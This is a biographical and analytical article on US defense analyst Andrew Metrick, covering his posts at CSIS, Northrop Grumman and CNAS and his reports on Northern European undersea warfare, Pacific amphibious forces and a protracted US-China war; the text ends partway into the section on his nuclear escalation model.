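# Andrew Metrick: career and main publications of a US defense analyst

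## Education, posts and collaborators

Andrew Metrick is an American defense analyst. He has written about naval forces in Europe and the Pacific, the chance that a war between the United States and China would last much longer than their leaders expected, and how the Pentagon buys new technology. He published most of this work while on the staff of two Washington think tanks, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). Between those jobs, he worked for the arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman. He is not the Andrew Metrick who is a professor of finance at the Yale School of Management.

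Think tank analysts publish policy research under their own names and speak at public events, while analysts at an arms company write mostly for the company and its customers. As a result, Metrick's public record is fairly full for his think tank years and close to empty for his time in industry.

### Education

Metrick has a BA in international affairs from George Washington University and an MA in security studies from Georgetown University, according to CNAS, which gives no dates for the degrees. His academic interests were military innovation theory and technology diffusion. Military innovation theory is about why armed forces change the way they fight, and why they sometimes don't when a new weapon seems to call for it. Technology diffusion is the spread of a weapon or technique from the country that first has it to others. The aircraft carrier is a standard case for both. The British,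 American and Japanese navies all had carriers between the world wars but disagreed about their purpose.

Metrick was still interested in innovation in May 2024, when he tried in *Differentiating innovation* to establish what the Pentagon means by the word.

### CSIS

At CSIS, Metrick worked in the International Security Program, which covers defense strategy and military forces. CSIS is a bipartisan, nonprofit policy research organization founded in 1962, according to the institutional note in Cancian (2024, in *Security in the Western Pacific*). It had 220 full-time staff in mid-2016.

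His earliest known title there is research assistant, which he held when he contributed to *Advancing U.S.-Australian Combined Amphibious Capabilities*, a study of how American and Australian forces could land troops from the sea together. His four co-authors included Maren Leed, a senior adviser at CSIS; George Flynn, a retired lieutenant general; and Hoskins.

By the summer of 2016 he had moved up one step to research associate, and two reports that credited him came out within about two months. *Landing Together* (Hicks, Cancian and colleagues, 2016), published in June, covered amphibious forces in the Pacific. *Undersea warfare in Northern Europe* (Hicks, Metrick and colleagues, 2016) followed, and covered Russian submarines and the decline of Western antisubmarine warfare, the work of finding, tracking and, in war, sinking submarines.

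Kathleen Hicks was Metrick's most important collaborator at CSIS. She was a senior vice president and directed the International Security Program, which made her his superior, and she was project director for both 2016 reports. Hicks and Metrick wrote the submarine report with Lisa Sawyer Samp, a senior fellow, and Kathleen Weinberger, a research intern. They wrote the amphibious report with Mark Cancian, a senior adviser, and John Schaus, a fellow.

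Neither author list assigns chapters, so it is hard to say which parts of these reports are Metrick's own. CSIS held an event on the submarine report on July 22, 2016, and two days later Defense & Aerospace Report (2016), a trade news outlet, carried Metrick's discussion of its findings. He also adapted the report into an article under his name alone, *Putting it Back Together Again*, for the Center for International Maritime Security (CIMSEC), which publishes essays on naval affairs. As a research associate who presented the report publicly and adapted it for another outlet, he probably did a good share of the work on it. His author note for CIMSEC lists amphibious warfare, maritime capabilities and unmanned systems as his subjects up to that point.

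Metrick and Hicks then wrote a second report on northern European waters, *Contested Seas* (CSIS, 2018), this time without other named authors. It deals with maritime domain awareness, which means knowing what is on, above and under a stretch of sea by collecting, combining and sharing sensor data and intelligence. The heads of the German and Swedish navies attended the launch at CSIS on April 12, 2018. According to the report, the Swedish defense company Saab paid for the event. Such corporate sponsorship is common at Washington think tanks and does not show that Saab had any say in the report, but Saab sells submarines and naval sensors, and the report recommends more spending on such equipment.

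At CSIS, Metrick rose from research associate to associate fellow, the title CNAS uses for his time there. The dates of his promotion and departure are not available.

Hicks, Metrick's former boss, later became Deputy Secretary of Defense, the second-highest civilian post in the Pentagon, in the Biden administration. She was the chief sponsor of Replicator, an initiative she announced in August 2023 to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. Metrick, who was at CNAS by then, wrote an op-ed about what Replicator would need to succeed. It is one of three op-eds listed in Breaking Defense's *Stories by Andrew Metrick*.

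### Northrop Grumman: campaign analysis and wargaming

Metrick was a campaign analyst and wargamer at Northrop Grumman, one of the largest American arms manufacturers, which builds the B-21 bomber. According to CNAS (2022), his job was to estimate what a war against a peer, a state of comparable military strength, would demand in munitions, posture (where forces and their bases are) and logistics.

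Campaign analysis is the quantitative study of how a whole military campaign might unfold, including the weapons, bases and supplies it would use. An analyst starts with a scenario that specifies who is fighting, over what, with which forces and from which bases. The analyst then moves the war forward in steps, often of a day, and calculates how many weapons each side can fire in each step, how many get through, what they destroy and what arrives to replace the losses.

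An example with invented numbers shows why munitions, posture and logistics belong in the same calculation. If we consider only munitions, a force that has 1,000 long-range missiles, fires 60 a day and receives 10 new ones a day from the factory will run out after 20 days, because its stock shrinks by 50 a day.

Now suppose enemy attacks close half of the airfields from which the force launches. It can then fire only 30 missiles a day, so the stock lasts 50 days. This makes the shortage look smaller, but the force is hitting half as many targets each day and may lose the campaign with missiles left over.

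In the last case, the airfields are open again, but only 300 of the 1,000 missiles are in the theater of war, and ships and aircraft can bring in 25 a day from depots at home. The stock in the theater falls by 35 a day and runs out on the ninth day. From then on, the force can fire only 25 missiles a day, even though about 500 are still in the depots. An analyst who looked only at the total stock would have missed this limit.

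Real models track many types of weapon at once and allow for chance, but the logic is similar. One weakness, as in the example, is that the answer depends on the inputs. Stockpiles and hit rates are often secret, and the enemy's plans are a guess. A careful analyst therefore runs the calculation many times with different values to see which ones change the outcome.

CNAS mentions several other methods that Metrick uses. Operations research is the mathematics of deciding how best to use limited resources, such as which ships should carry which cargo. Geographic information systems map ranges and distances, and can show, for instance, how many airfields a given missile can reach. Open-source collection gathers information from public material such as satellite photographs, official documents and press reports.

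According to CNAS, Metrick's analysis at Northrop Grumman and the models behind it won several awards for innovation. CNAS does not name the awards, say who gave them, or identify any study that came out of the work. Outsiders therefore cannot check the quality of his analysis there, although they know what kind it was.

Metrick's later work at CNAS used tabletop exercises, which are discussion-based wargames in which teams decide what their side would do in a written scenario. Typically, the organizers hand out the scenario, each team discusses its options and chooses a move, and the organizers judge the results and describe the new situation for the next turn.

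A computed model has no players, so its author must write each decision into the program beforehand as a rule, such as "if a base loses its runway, move its aircraft to the nearest open one." The program can then run thousands of times with one number changed each time, which makes it good for finding out which quantities matter. Its results can't include a move that the rules don't allow for. Players in a tabletop exercise can think of such moves, and their arguments with each other are often the most useful result. But a group of experts can play a scenario only a few times, and a different group might have chosen differently, so two or three games can't establish how likely an outcome is.

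How the organizers set up an exercise also limits what they can learn from it. CNAS's *Over the Brink* (2024), which Metrick co-wrote, draws on two tabletop exercises about a long war over Taiwan. In both, the organizers scripted a Chinese nuclear strike on several American military targets at the end of the first move, then let the teams play freely for two or three turns. This was a reasonable way to study how the United States might respond, and the exercises did reveal deep disagreement about nuclear retaliation. Because the strike was scripted, they could not show whether China would choose to launch one. Metrick and his co-authors also used the exercises and other research to build what they call an escalation model, which is a conceptual framework for thinking about risk, not a computed model of the kind described above.

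### CNAS

CNAS is also a Washington think tank focused on national security and defense. It announced on December 13, 2022 that Metrick was joining its Defense Program as a fellow. Stacie Pettyjohn, the program's director, cited his "deep experience conducting operations analysis" and his range of methods. According to the announcement, his research interest is how operational plans connect to strategic objectives, particularly in a long, global war against peer states.

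Pettyjohn became his main collaborator at CNAS. According to a CNAS biography (2024), she had spent more than ten years at the RAND Corporation, a large research organization that does much of its work for the US military, and taught a graduate course on wargaming at Johns Hopkins University. In 2023, she and Hannah Dennis produced a study of how a war over Taiwan could turn nuclear in its early stages. *Rolling the Iron Dice*, which Metrick wrote alone and CNAS (2023) released on November 9, dealt with why such a war might drag on. *Over the Brink* combined the two subjects, examining how the risk of nuclear use changes once a war has become a long one. Metrick, Philip Sheers and Pettyjohn wrote it, and CNAS (2024) published it on August 6. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, a Pentagon agency that deals with weapons of mass destruction, funded the research.

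Metrick also had an organizing role. When CNAS (2023) launched its Defense Technology Task Force on October 5, it named him executive director. The task force was to look for ways across the "valley of death," the gap in which promising military prototypes get stuck before anyone buys them in quantity. Its three chairs had all held senior Pentagon posts:

- Robert Work had been Deputy Secretary of Defense.
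- Ellen Lord had been the under secretary in charge of acquisition.
- Michael Brown had run the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military.

The rest of the research staff were Sheers and Molly Campbell, both research assistants in the Defense Program (CNAS, *Defense Technology Task Force*). A decade earlier, CNAS had formed a group on much the same subject, led by another former deputy secretary, William Lynn, and the retired admiral James Stavridis (Weisgerber 2014, *Lynn, Stavridis to Lead CNAS Strategy, Technology, Industry Task Force*).

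Metrick's profile lists an event called "Swarms over the Strait," on drones in a war over Taiwan. Pettyjohn, Dennis and Campbell wrote the CNAS report of the same title, which is easy to credit to Metrick by mistake. He spoke about the subject alongside Pettyjohn and Work on June 27, 2024, on a panel that Becca Wasser moderated, according to CNAS's *Virtual Event* (2024).

### Current role

Metrick has probably left CNAS. A copy of his CNAS profile from February 2026 still lists him as a fellow in the Defense Program, but the newest datable items on it are from 2024. On the page for the task force's launch, he is a fellow in the October 2023 text but a former fellow in the author note underneath, which CNAS must have updated later. The note beneath the announcement of *Rolling the Iron Dice* already described him as a former fellow in November 2024.

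CNAS still listed him as a fellow for the drone panel in late June 2024, so he most likely left in the second half of that year. CNAS does not say where he went, and no public mention of a later post has turned up. His most recent op-ed for Breaking Defense is the one on innovation from May 2024.

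## Assessments of naval forces in Northern Europe and the Pacific

Most of what Metrick published at CSIS was regional force assessment, a common type of think tank report. Analysts work out what an opponent is trying to do in a region and what ships, aircraft and bases it has to do it. They then list what the allies have in the same waters, identify tasks the allies couldn't carry out, and recommend purchases, bases or organizational changes to fill the gaps. Almost all of their information is public. For example, Metrick took the submarine totals in his CIMSEC article from *The Military Balance*, a yearbook of the world's armed forces.

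This method counts ships and, unlike campaign analysis, doesn't calculate how the fighting would go. It can show that Germany had 14 submarines in 2000 and five in 2016, but it can't establish how many Germany needs, because that depends on what Russia intends and how a war would unfold.

### Russian submarines and the Western response

*Undersea Warfare in Northern Europe* (Hicks, Metrick and colleagues, 2016) begins with a series of incidents, including three suspected intrusions by Russian submarines. In 2014, the Swedish navy searched the islands off Stockholm for a week with helicopters, minesweepers and 200 personnel. In April 2015, the Finnish navy dropped small depth charges to warn off a possible submarine. From late 2014, the Royal Navy suspected that a submarine was operating near Faslane in Scotland, the home port of all British submarines. Britain had retired its submarine-hunting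 patrol planes in 2010, so it had to ask allies for help. Russia denied involvement in all three cases, and neither Sweden nor Finland officially blamed it.

The authors nevertheless thought it "highly probable" that the Stockholm intruder was Russian. They pointed to press reports of an emergency radio call in Russian and to the timing, a month after Sweden agreed with NATO on how it would host allied forces. Metrick acknowledged in his CIMSEC article that this evidence was circumstantial, but he found it overwhelming. The authors' own ship count also suggests that Russia had little to send into the Baltic. Its Baltic Fleet had two submarines, both from the 1980s, and one was under repair. The authors thought the other might have been responsible for the reported violations.

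Hicks and colleagues attributed three aims to the Russian navy: protecting the submarines that carry Russia's nuclear missiles, sea denial, and using submarines to send political signals. Sea denial means keeping an enemy from using an area of sea without trying to control it oneself. For Russia, this mainly means sinking American and allied ships before they can strike Russian territory. Submarines can send political signals because they are normally hidden. A captain can briefly reveal one and leave the other side to mount an expensive search, as Sweden did, without ever being sure what was there.

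The paper describes much of the reported Russian aggression as a return to ordinary exercises, sea trials and transits. It cites an estimate that patrols had risen by 50 percent in a year, but notes that the fleet had sailed very little after the Cold War. Weak allied defenses make a hostile operation easier, but they aren't evidence that Russia is planning one. In February 2016, NATO's naval commander, Vice Admiral Clive Johnstone, said that Russian submarines were more active than at any time since the Cold War and that Russia's intentions were unclear, according to The Barents Observer's *Report encourages Norway to reopen Olavsvern submarine support base* (2016).

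The force counts also show how little public information there is on submarines. Hicks and colleagues put the Russian fleet at about 56 submarines, down from the 240 that Russia inherited from the Soviet Union. Russia claimed 42 in the Northern Fleet, its largest, but Hicks and colleagues estimated that between 22 and 31 were active. Most of that range comes from the small nuclear-powered submarines that Russia uses for secret work on the seabed. They could say only that between two and nine of these were in service. These submarines are the most relevant to concerns that Russia will tap or cut undersea cables.

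They had better figures for the allies:

| Country | Submarines in 2000 | Submarines in 2016 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 14 | 5 | −9 |
| United Kingdom | 12 | 7 | −5 |
| Norway | 10 | 6 | −4 |
| Sweden | 9 | 5 | −4 |
| Denmark | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| United States | 74 | 71 | −3 |
| France | 7 | 6 | −1 |
| Netherlands | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Poland | 3 | 5 | +2 |
| Total | 136 | 109 | −27 |

The European total fell from 62 submarines to 38, including five Polish boats, four of which the authors thought were probably of no use in combat. They also concluded that the United States now supplied 65 percent of the combined force, a figure Metrick repeated in his article. This figure is less reliable because the American total seems to include ballistic missile submarines, which the British and French totals leave out. The authors elsewhere give the US Navy 53 attack submarines. The American share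 falls to about 58 percent if we count only attack submarines, and to 38 percent (23 of 60) if we count only the boats listed for the North Atlantic and the Baltic.

Location and design limited what the remaining boats could do. French attack submarines at Toulon, on the Mediterranean, would need about six days to reach the Baltic or the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, which Russia's Northern Fleet passes through to enter the Atlantic. The newest class of American attack submarines is 377 feet long, and the Baltic averages only 200 feet deep. Sweden's Gotland-class submarines, which are about 200 feet long, suit those waters much better.

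Hicks and colleagues concluded that NATO and its partners could not quickly counter Russian submarines in much of the North Atlantic and the Baltic, and they blamed poor cooperation as much as the shortage of ships. Antisubmarine warfare depends on several forces working in sequence, as Breaking Defense's *NATO Not Ready As Russian Sub Threat Rises* (2016) explained. Fixed sensors on the seabed give the first alarm, a patrol plane investigates, and a submarine follows the intruder. Surface ships with sonar and helicopters guard convoys and narrow passages. If these forces belong to different countries, the countries have to share some of their most secret data, and Sweden and Finland were not in NATO at the time. The European Union did not include the United States, and Nordic Defence Cooperation (NORDEFCO), a forum of the Nordic countries, did not include the United States, Germany, Poland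 or Britain.

Outside experts broadly agreed that the allies had let their skills and equipment decline, but disagreed about how much. The authors called it "questionable" whether the permanent American sensors in the Atlantic still worked against modern Russian submarines. Bryan Clark, a former aide to the head of the US Navy, told Breaking Defense that the navy had reinvigorated the network since the 1990s. The sensors' performance is secret, so outsiders can't tell who was right.

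In his CIMSEC article, Metrick wrote that the American admiral James Foggo might have overstated Russia's recovery by declaring a "Fourth Battle of the Atlantic." His main criticism was that NATO had gone too far in the 1990s when it shifted from defending its own territory to managing conflicts elsewhere. He cited Germany's new F125 frigate, the largest surface warship the country had built in more than 60 years, which had little or no ability to fight submarines. He added that a generation of naval officers had never learned in detail how to counter Russian submarines. He argued that NATO's annual exercises couldn't teach them this and should come at the end of regular training at home.

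### Recommendations on submarines

The 2016 recommendations covered organization, equipment and bases. According to the executive summary, which Strategic Study India (2016) reposted, the authors wanted NATO to use NORDEFCO as a bridge to Sweden and Finland. They also proposed a shared center of excellence for antisubmarine research, planning and doctrine. Breaking Defense listed more detailed proposals, including a center where countries would combine their submarine sightings and a course modeled on "Perisher," the British navy's notoriously hard training for submarine commanders.

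The authors wanted a network of sensors and weapons on aircraft, ships, submarines and satellites, and gave "payloads" priority over "platforms." They thought it more important for Norwegian and British patrol planes to carry compatible sensors than to be the same model.

Uncrewed systems were part of this mix. Defense Daily's *Unmanned Systems Could Help NATO Counter Russian Subs, Report Says* highlighted uncrewed aircraft, which can carry large payloads on long flights. Clark, who did not co-write the report, went further and said the US Navy would need uncrewed vessels to trail Russian submarines because it could keep only a few of its own submarines in Europe. Hicks and colleagues thought underwater drones might eventually transform undersea warfare, but doubted that Russia could match Western ones because it had failed to build good large aerial drones.

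The recommendations on bases were the most concrete. The authors wanted the United States to reopen the Keflavik air station in Iceland for antisubmarine patrols, and Norway to take back Olavsvern, a former submarine base near Tromsø that it had sold to a private company in 2013. They conceded that reopening all of Olavsvern might cost too much, but said part of it could support visiting American, British and French submarines as well as Norway's own.

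Hicks and colleagues described the A26, Sweden's next class of submarines, as "a step change" in what a small submarine could do. They had support from Saab North America, and Saab was building the A26, so their praise should probably be discounted a little. The decline in European fleets, however, is documented independently in public figures.

### *Contested Seas* and maritime domain awareness

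Metrick and Hicks addressed the broader problem of maritime domain awareness in *Contested Seas*, which CSIS published in paperback on March 19, 2018. They divided this task into collecting raw data, analyzing it, and getting the results to the people who have to act, and a failure at any step makes the others useless. For example, a radar station might pick up a fishing boat and an analyst might notice that it has stopped above a power cable, but a coast guard ship would still need the message in time to investigate.

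They named three Russian capabilities that made this work harder, according to the summary that CSIS published:

- Russia could disguise military activity by using civilian ships, combat swimmers or seabed craft.
- It could jam signals and attack computer networks, including the satellite navigation on which civilian ships rely.
- Its new long-range missiles let ships strike targets across Northern Europe without leaving the Barents or White Seas.

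The missiles changed the problem that Hicks and Metrick had described two years earlier. Monitoring the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain will detect a submarine on its way to the Atlantic, but not one that fires from close to its home port.

CSIS traced many of the shortcomings to the origins of maritime domain awareness, which the United States had developed after 2004 mainly for civil security and Europeans had adapted to illicit traffic in the Mediterranean. NATO therefore tended to monitor the air, surface and depths of the Baltic separately, and antisubmarine warfare had little connection to the rest. Sharing data with Sweden and Finland was hard because they were still outside the alliance. In the Norwegian Sea, the United States was reluctant to share its most secret information, and stocks had run very low of sonobuoys, the floating sensors that aircrews drop to listen for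 submarines and seldom recover.

Metrick and Hicks highlighted seven recommendations. Three concerned analysts: a Baltic center at the naval headquarters in Rostock, Germany, a small team there to study disguised attacks, and a training course for intelligence officers. Two others were a classified data system for the Baltic that both NATO members and partners could use, and a shared framework for operations there. The last two were to include undersea sensors and antisubmarine warfare in the common picture, and to buy large stocks of advanced sonobuoys and the equipment to process their signals. Most of these would cost little compared with a new submarine. The main difficulty was political, because governments would have to share what they knew with one another.

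### What NATO and its members did afterward

The recommendation on Keflavik came closest to being carried out, but there is little reason to credit the report, since Hicks and colleagues noted that the US Navy had already announced rotating patrol flights from there. According to CNAS (2017), the United States planned the following year to use part of its fund for deterrence in Europe to modernize the station's facilities for its new P-8 patrol planes.

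Norway rejected the proposal for Olavsvern within days. Øystein Bø, a state secretary in the defense ministry, told The Barents Observer that the navy had built up other sites in the north since the base closed and had no need to return.

The advice on Sweden and Finland has since become outdated. In 2016, Metrick sought an arrangement that respected their neutrality, and the two CSIS reports assumed they would stay outside NATO for the time being. Both countries applied to join after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Finland became a member in April 2023 and Sweden in March 2024 (European Security & Defence, *Turning the tide*, 2025). Their membership removed the main legal obstacle to sharing data and planning operations together, more completely than a NORDEFCO bridge could have.

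NATO also increased its surveillance of the Baltic, mainly in response to damaged cables. It launched Baltic Sentry in January 2025, after a December 2024 incident involving the ship Eagle S and the Estlink 2 power cable, according to *Hybrid coercion and maritime deterrence in the Baltic Sea*. It has also set up a center for the security of undersea infrastructure, the subject of CSIS's *NATO's Role in Protecting Critical Undersea Infrastructure*. Both measures fit the concerns raised in *Contested Seas*, but neither is quite what Metrick and Hicks proposed, and there is no sign in the accounts of these measures that the report influenced them.

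The gaps have not closed. In June 2026, Vilnius University's *Protecting Critical Undersea Infrastructure* was still urging the Nordic and Baltic countries to improve their maritime domain awareness, and listed the difficulty of proving intent among the problems. The Royal Institution of Naval Architects' *Wargaming Baltic Sentry* (2026) describes a wargame that showed similar problems. In one scenario, the defenders did not discover an attack until it was over and could not be certain who was behind it. When the organizers gave them uncrewed aircraft, surface vessels and underwater vehicles, the attackers called off at least one attack because they feared inspection, but an enemy underwater drone still slipped through a gap in the patrols. These results give some support to the mix of crewed and uncrewed systems proposed in 2016, and suggest that underwater activity is still the hardest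 to monitor.

### Amphibious forces in the Pacific

Hicks and colleagues published *Landing Together* on June 29, 2016. Australia, India, Japan, the Philippines, Singapore and South Korea were all investing in amphibious forces, and the report examined whether this would relieve the US Navy and Marine Corps of some of their work. It did not focus on a single opponent.

After interviews with officers, officials and outside experts, Hicks and colleagues tested each country's forces against three written scenarios: bringing relief after a magnitude 8.1 earthquake, evacuating 1,500 citizens from a country in revolt, and raiding the base of a well-armed terrorist group. They rated the forces from red to green on command and control, maneuver, fires (the use of weapons to support the landing), intelligence, logistics and force protection. Green meant a force was about as good as a standard American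 amphibious group with its Marines, and red meant it couldn't do the job at an acceptable risk.

They found that help from allies would come slowly, and that demand for American forces would probably rise for some years. Countries with new ships want to train with the US Marines, and the exercises become more complex as the countries improve. They estimated that such exercises already took up almost 450 days of ship time a year, not counting the long voyages across the Pacific. In the scenarios, allies most often needed American help with medical care, logistics, command and control, and air transport of people and supplies.

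The United States had fewer ships to meet this demand. Its amphibious fleet shrank from 64 ships in 1975 to 30 in 2016, but its total tonnage fell by only about 7 percent because the average ship had roughly doubled in size. The larger ships could carry more, but the smaller fleet could not be in as many places at once. A footnote credits these figures to an unpublished analysis by Metrick and Christine Wilkes, so they are among the few parts of the CSIS reports that we can trace to him.

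Many of the recommendations were to use smaller or cheaper vessels for routine work. One was to try out Army cargo ships in exercises with less capable partners, and another was to move two supply ships from Guam to ports in Southeast Asia. But a fleet with cheaper ships could still cost more overall. Buying more support ships based on commercial designs was estimated to cost $10 billion to $15 billion more than the baseline, partly because such ships spend more of the year at sea and so cost more to run.

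Huntington Ingalls, which builds amphibious ships for the US Navy, sponsored the paper. The paper made at least one recommendation against the company's obvious interest, suggesting that a Japanese or South Korean shipyard might build the hulls of a new support ship.

Because the American group was green by definition, the color ratings could show where allies fell short of it but not whether it was good enough. Metrick and his coauthors said an absolute standard would have been better in theory but would have required extensive modeling. They also left out a large landing against a defended coast, which they thought almost none of the six countries could attempt. The ratings are therefore of little use in judging how these forces would perform in a war with China, which became Metrick's main subject at CNAS.

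## Studies of a long war between the United States and China

On April 19, 2023, CNAS and a committee of the House of Representatives ran a tabletop exercise about a conflict with China. In a written statement to Congress on the lessons, Pettyjohn, Wasser and Metrick then said that the implications for a protracted war needed more research before Congress could act on them. Metrick took up the subject of protracted war that November in CNAS's *Rolling the Iron Dice* (2023). He argued that a war over Taiwan was increasingly likely to last longer than leaders expected.

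He based this argument on military history, both armed forces' doctrine and four decades of precision weapons development, not on a game or a campaign model. American planners had spent about ten years preparing for a fait accompli like Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014, in which an aggressor seizes territory before the victim's distant allies can respond. Russia tried something similar on a much larger scale in Ukraine in 2022, but it failed and the war went on. Metrick thought that planners had given too little attention to the possibility that a war with China would also continue after a failed attempt at a quick victory.

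### Exhaustion, sanctuary and protraction

Metrick's argument relies on three terms. Exhaustion is the point at which a side has used up too much of its offensive power to mount large attacks. Sanctuary is enough freedom from enemy attack to rebuild. Protraction occurs after at least one cycle of exhaustion and recovery. Metrick also defined a protracted war more simply as one that lasts longer than leaders expect.

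The invented force in the earlier example of campaign analysis used up its 1,000 missiles in 20 days. If it then stopped firing, the factory, which made 10 a day, would need another 100 days to replace the whole stock. One cycle might therefore be three weeks of heavy fighting followed by more than three months of relative quiet, provided that the enemy was equally short of weapons.

Metrick did not set a number of days after which a war counts as protracted. He thought a war of bloody battles could become protracted much sooner than a war of cautious engagements. This is reasonable, but his reference to leaders' expectations makes protraction hard to forecast. An analyst would have to know what leaders in Washington and Beijing privately expect, and they may expect different things.

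Under the simpler definition, a three-year war would also no longer be protracted if both governments took Metrick's advice and planned for one, although it would be just as destructive. This could matter in practice. Sheena Chestnut Greitens (2025), an associate professor of public affairs at the University of Texas, wrote in *Pathways to Protraction* that Chinese military texts mostly warn against long wars, but that thinking in China may be shifting because of the war in Ukraine. The cycle of exhaustion and recovery is a better test, since outsiders could at least partly observe it.

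### Four reasons to expect a long war

Metrick started from the premise that both sides want a quick conventional victory and neither has the means to achieve one. Chinese doctrine emphasizes "system destruction warfare," which means disabling the networks that hold an enemy force together. American planners emphasize denial, which here means sinking the invasion fleet before China can take Taiwan. Both approaches use large numbers of advanced weapons early. These weapons could do great damage, but Metrick saw no way for either side to win the war quickly with them, and he thought both sides confused success in an operation with success in the war. If the United States sank the fleet, for example, China would still want Taiwan and could build more ships.

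The early attacks would also use up the best munitions. Once both sides had run short, the fighting would ebb and each would be safe enough to rearm. Metrick acknowledged that economic pressure and nonviolent disruption could slow this rebuilding, but he did not think they could stop it.

Nuclear weapons would encourage both restraint and risk-taking. Fear of what Metrick called the nuclear "cliff" would lead both sides to bargain tacitly over which targets they could attack with conventional weapons. This would probably protect some of the factories and depots that each side needed to rebuild. But both would also want escalation dominance, the ability to come out ahead at the next level of violence, and might take greater risks to keep it. Restraint seems more likely than risk-taking to lengthen a war, because a gamble can also end a war quickly.

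The remaining reason is the gap between military culmination, when a side can no longer continue its offensive, and a political settlement. Metrick expected information warfare and ordinary misjudgment to give leaders and the public a false picture of the war, so that they would keep fighting after they should have negotiated. Greitens added that China's leaders sometimes struggle to get accurate information even in domestic crises, and that a failed invasion could threaten the regime's survival, which would give Xi Jinping a strong incentive to continue the war in the hope of wearing out Taiwan and the United States.

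For these reasons, Metrick wanted defense planners to plan for what comes "after denial" and to study many possible routes into a long war. He also wanted the United States to expand its defense industry, bring in more suppliers and find ways to switch factories to military production. He thought specialists in strategy and in operations should understand each other's work better, and that analysts should explain the limits of their tools to decision-makers.

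He said these recommendations were deliberately broad because the study lacked "sufficient analytic precision" for specifics. For example, he called for expanding the defense industry but set no target for missile production. He also gave no probability of protraction. CNAS was less cautious in its publicity. A CNAS conference page used the working subtitle "The Inescapable Reality of Protraction." The published subtitle refers only to an "increasing chance," but CNAS still called protraction "seemingly inevitable" in its press release. Because the study doesn't estimate how strong its four tendencies are, they can support the published subtitle but not the claim in the press release.

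### Would both sides run out of weapons?

Metrick's argument about sanctuary holds only if both sides run out of missiles. If American forces run out while China still has plenty, China can keep attacking American bases and might win the war fairly quickly.

There is good evidence that the United States would run short of munitions. The Heritage Foundation's *Assessing the U.S. Indo-Pacific Munitions System* describes modeled scenarios in which demand exceeds the stocks of many critical munitions as soon as the fighting becomes intense. The analysts expected the United States to exhaust its precision munitions in days.

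The 2026 war with Iran strained real American munitions stocks. In March, CNAS's *Can the United States Sustain Its War Against Iran?* (2026) described a military success that was steadily depleting scarce munitions. By October, the war had used up over half of the American inventory of high-end missile interceptors, according to a report by Carlton Haelig for CNAS. CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions* notes that the shortage reportedly became a major factor in the president's decisions about the war, but attributes it partly to older industrial and institutional problems. This evidence supports Metrick's claim that modern war uses up munitions very quickly, and his call for more production. But Iran is much weaker than China, and American shortages don't show when China would run out.

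In *American Defense Planning in the Shadow of Protracted War* (2024), Evan Montgomery and Julian Ouellet thought it unlikely that China could or would do enough damage to stop the United States from eventually rearming and attacking again, even if the United States ran out of weapons first. In their view, the result could be a long war to free Taiwan after China had already taken it. Montgomery directs research at the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defense think tank, and Ouellet is a researcher at the Institute for Defense Analyses.

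### Strategy and the routes into a long war

Montgomery and Ouellet agreed with Metrick that a long war was more likely than a short one, but they thought most preparations for it wrongly started with producing more munitions. More munitions let the United States fight its preferred short campaign for longer, but it still has to decide how to fight from the first day if it expects the war to last for years.

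They argued that a country in a long war should preserve its forces, even if this means sending fewer of them to Taiwan at the outset, and should attack the economic sources of the enemy's power. They wanted policymakers to consider targets on Chinese territory. Metrick's call to plan for "after denial" partly anticipated this criticism, since it was also about strategy. However, attacks on the economy inside China would conflict with the nuclear limits he described. The United States may have to choose between attacks too weak to end a long war and attacks that could turn it into a nuclear one.

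Greitens's article is mostly an extension of Metrick's work. She quoted with approval his observation that many different pathways lead to a protracted conflict, and she complained that few analysts had examined them systematically. A war could begin over the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers and China claims, or over a reef in the South China Sea. North Korea might exploit a crisis elsewhere. Each beginning would bring in different allies and leave the United States with different bases. She organized the problem around six questions:

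- Where and how does the conflict start?
- How does it evolve?
- What does China think about protracted war?
- What capabilities does China have when the war begins?
- How does it treat American allies?
- How do publics and economies react?

The opening of the war matters so much partly because China must decide whether to attack Japan. An attack would probably bring Japan into the war, but American aircraft there are easier to destroy early, before they disperse. If China holds back, it may face fewer enemies in the following months, but those it does face will have more of their bases intact.

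Greitens also pointed out that a war can change form several times. A failed landing, for instance, might turn into a blockade. American support for fighting would then be uncertain, since only 37 percent of Americans in a 2024 poll favored using the navy to break a blockade of Taiwan. A reluctant public could end American involvement early, a possibility that Metrick's four reasons don't cover well.

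The Strategist's *The protraction trap* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. It lists four forces that would make a regional war hard to end: pressure on governments' legitimacy, alliance politics, military stalemate and limits on nuclear escalation. The last two closely match Metrick's reasons, but it does not list munitions shortages.

### The exercises in *Over the Brink*

Metrick had largely left nuclear strikes out of *Rolling the Iron Dice*, noting only that a leader willing to take risks might use a small one to force an end to a war. In CNAS's *Avoiding the Brink* (2023), which also used two tabletop exercises, Pettyjohn and Dennis had concluded that China would see little advantage in using nuclear weapons early, when it still had a large conventional force, but that the pressure to use them might grow as conventional stocks ran down. CNAS's *Over the Brink* begins at that later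 stage of a war and covers nonstrategic nuclear weapons, which are meant for use against forces or bases in a theater of war rather than for long-range strikes on the enemy's homeland.

Metrick and his coauthors designed two games. In "Spike the Ball," China was slightly ahead and used nuclear weapons to end the war on favorable terms. In "Cold Stop," it was slightly behind and used them to avoid a worse outcome. Both games used the scripted strike described earlier, whose targets included Guam, Kwajalein Atoll and an American aircraft carrier group. The scenario was set in 2032, after about 45 days of war, according to an August 2024 column in The Economist, *If a China and America war went nuclear, who would win?*

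The authors acknowledged that a war of about 40 days might not look protracted. They chose an early date because they didn't think they could write a believable scenario set six months or a year into such a war, so they used the simpler definition, a war that lasts longer than leaders expect. By Metrick's stricter test, the war was probably not protracted yet, because both sides had used up many of their weapons but had hardly begun to recover. In the missile example, day 45 would fall in the first quarter of the lull. The games are better evidence about the first time both sides run short of weapons than about a war that lasts for years.

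### The conventional-nuclear crossfade

In *Over the Brink*, Metrick and his coauthors argued that, contrary to the usual assumption, a conventional attack could carry more risk of escalation than a nuclear one during a long war in the Pacific. They called their escalation model the "conventional-nuclear crossfade," after the film technique in which one image fades out while another appears.

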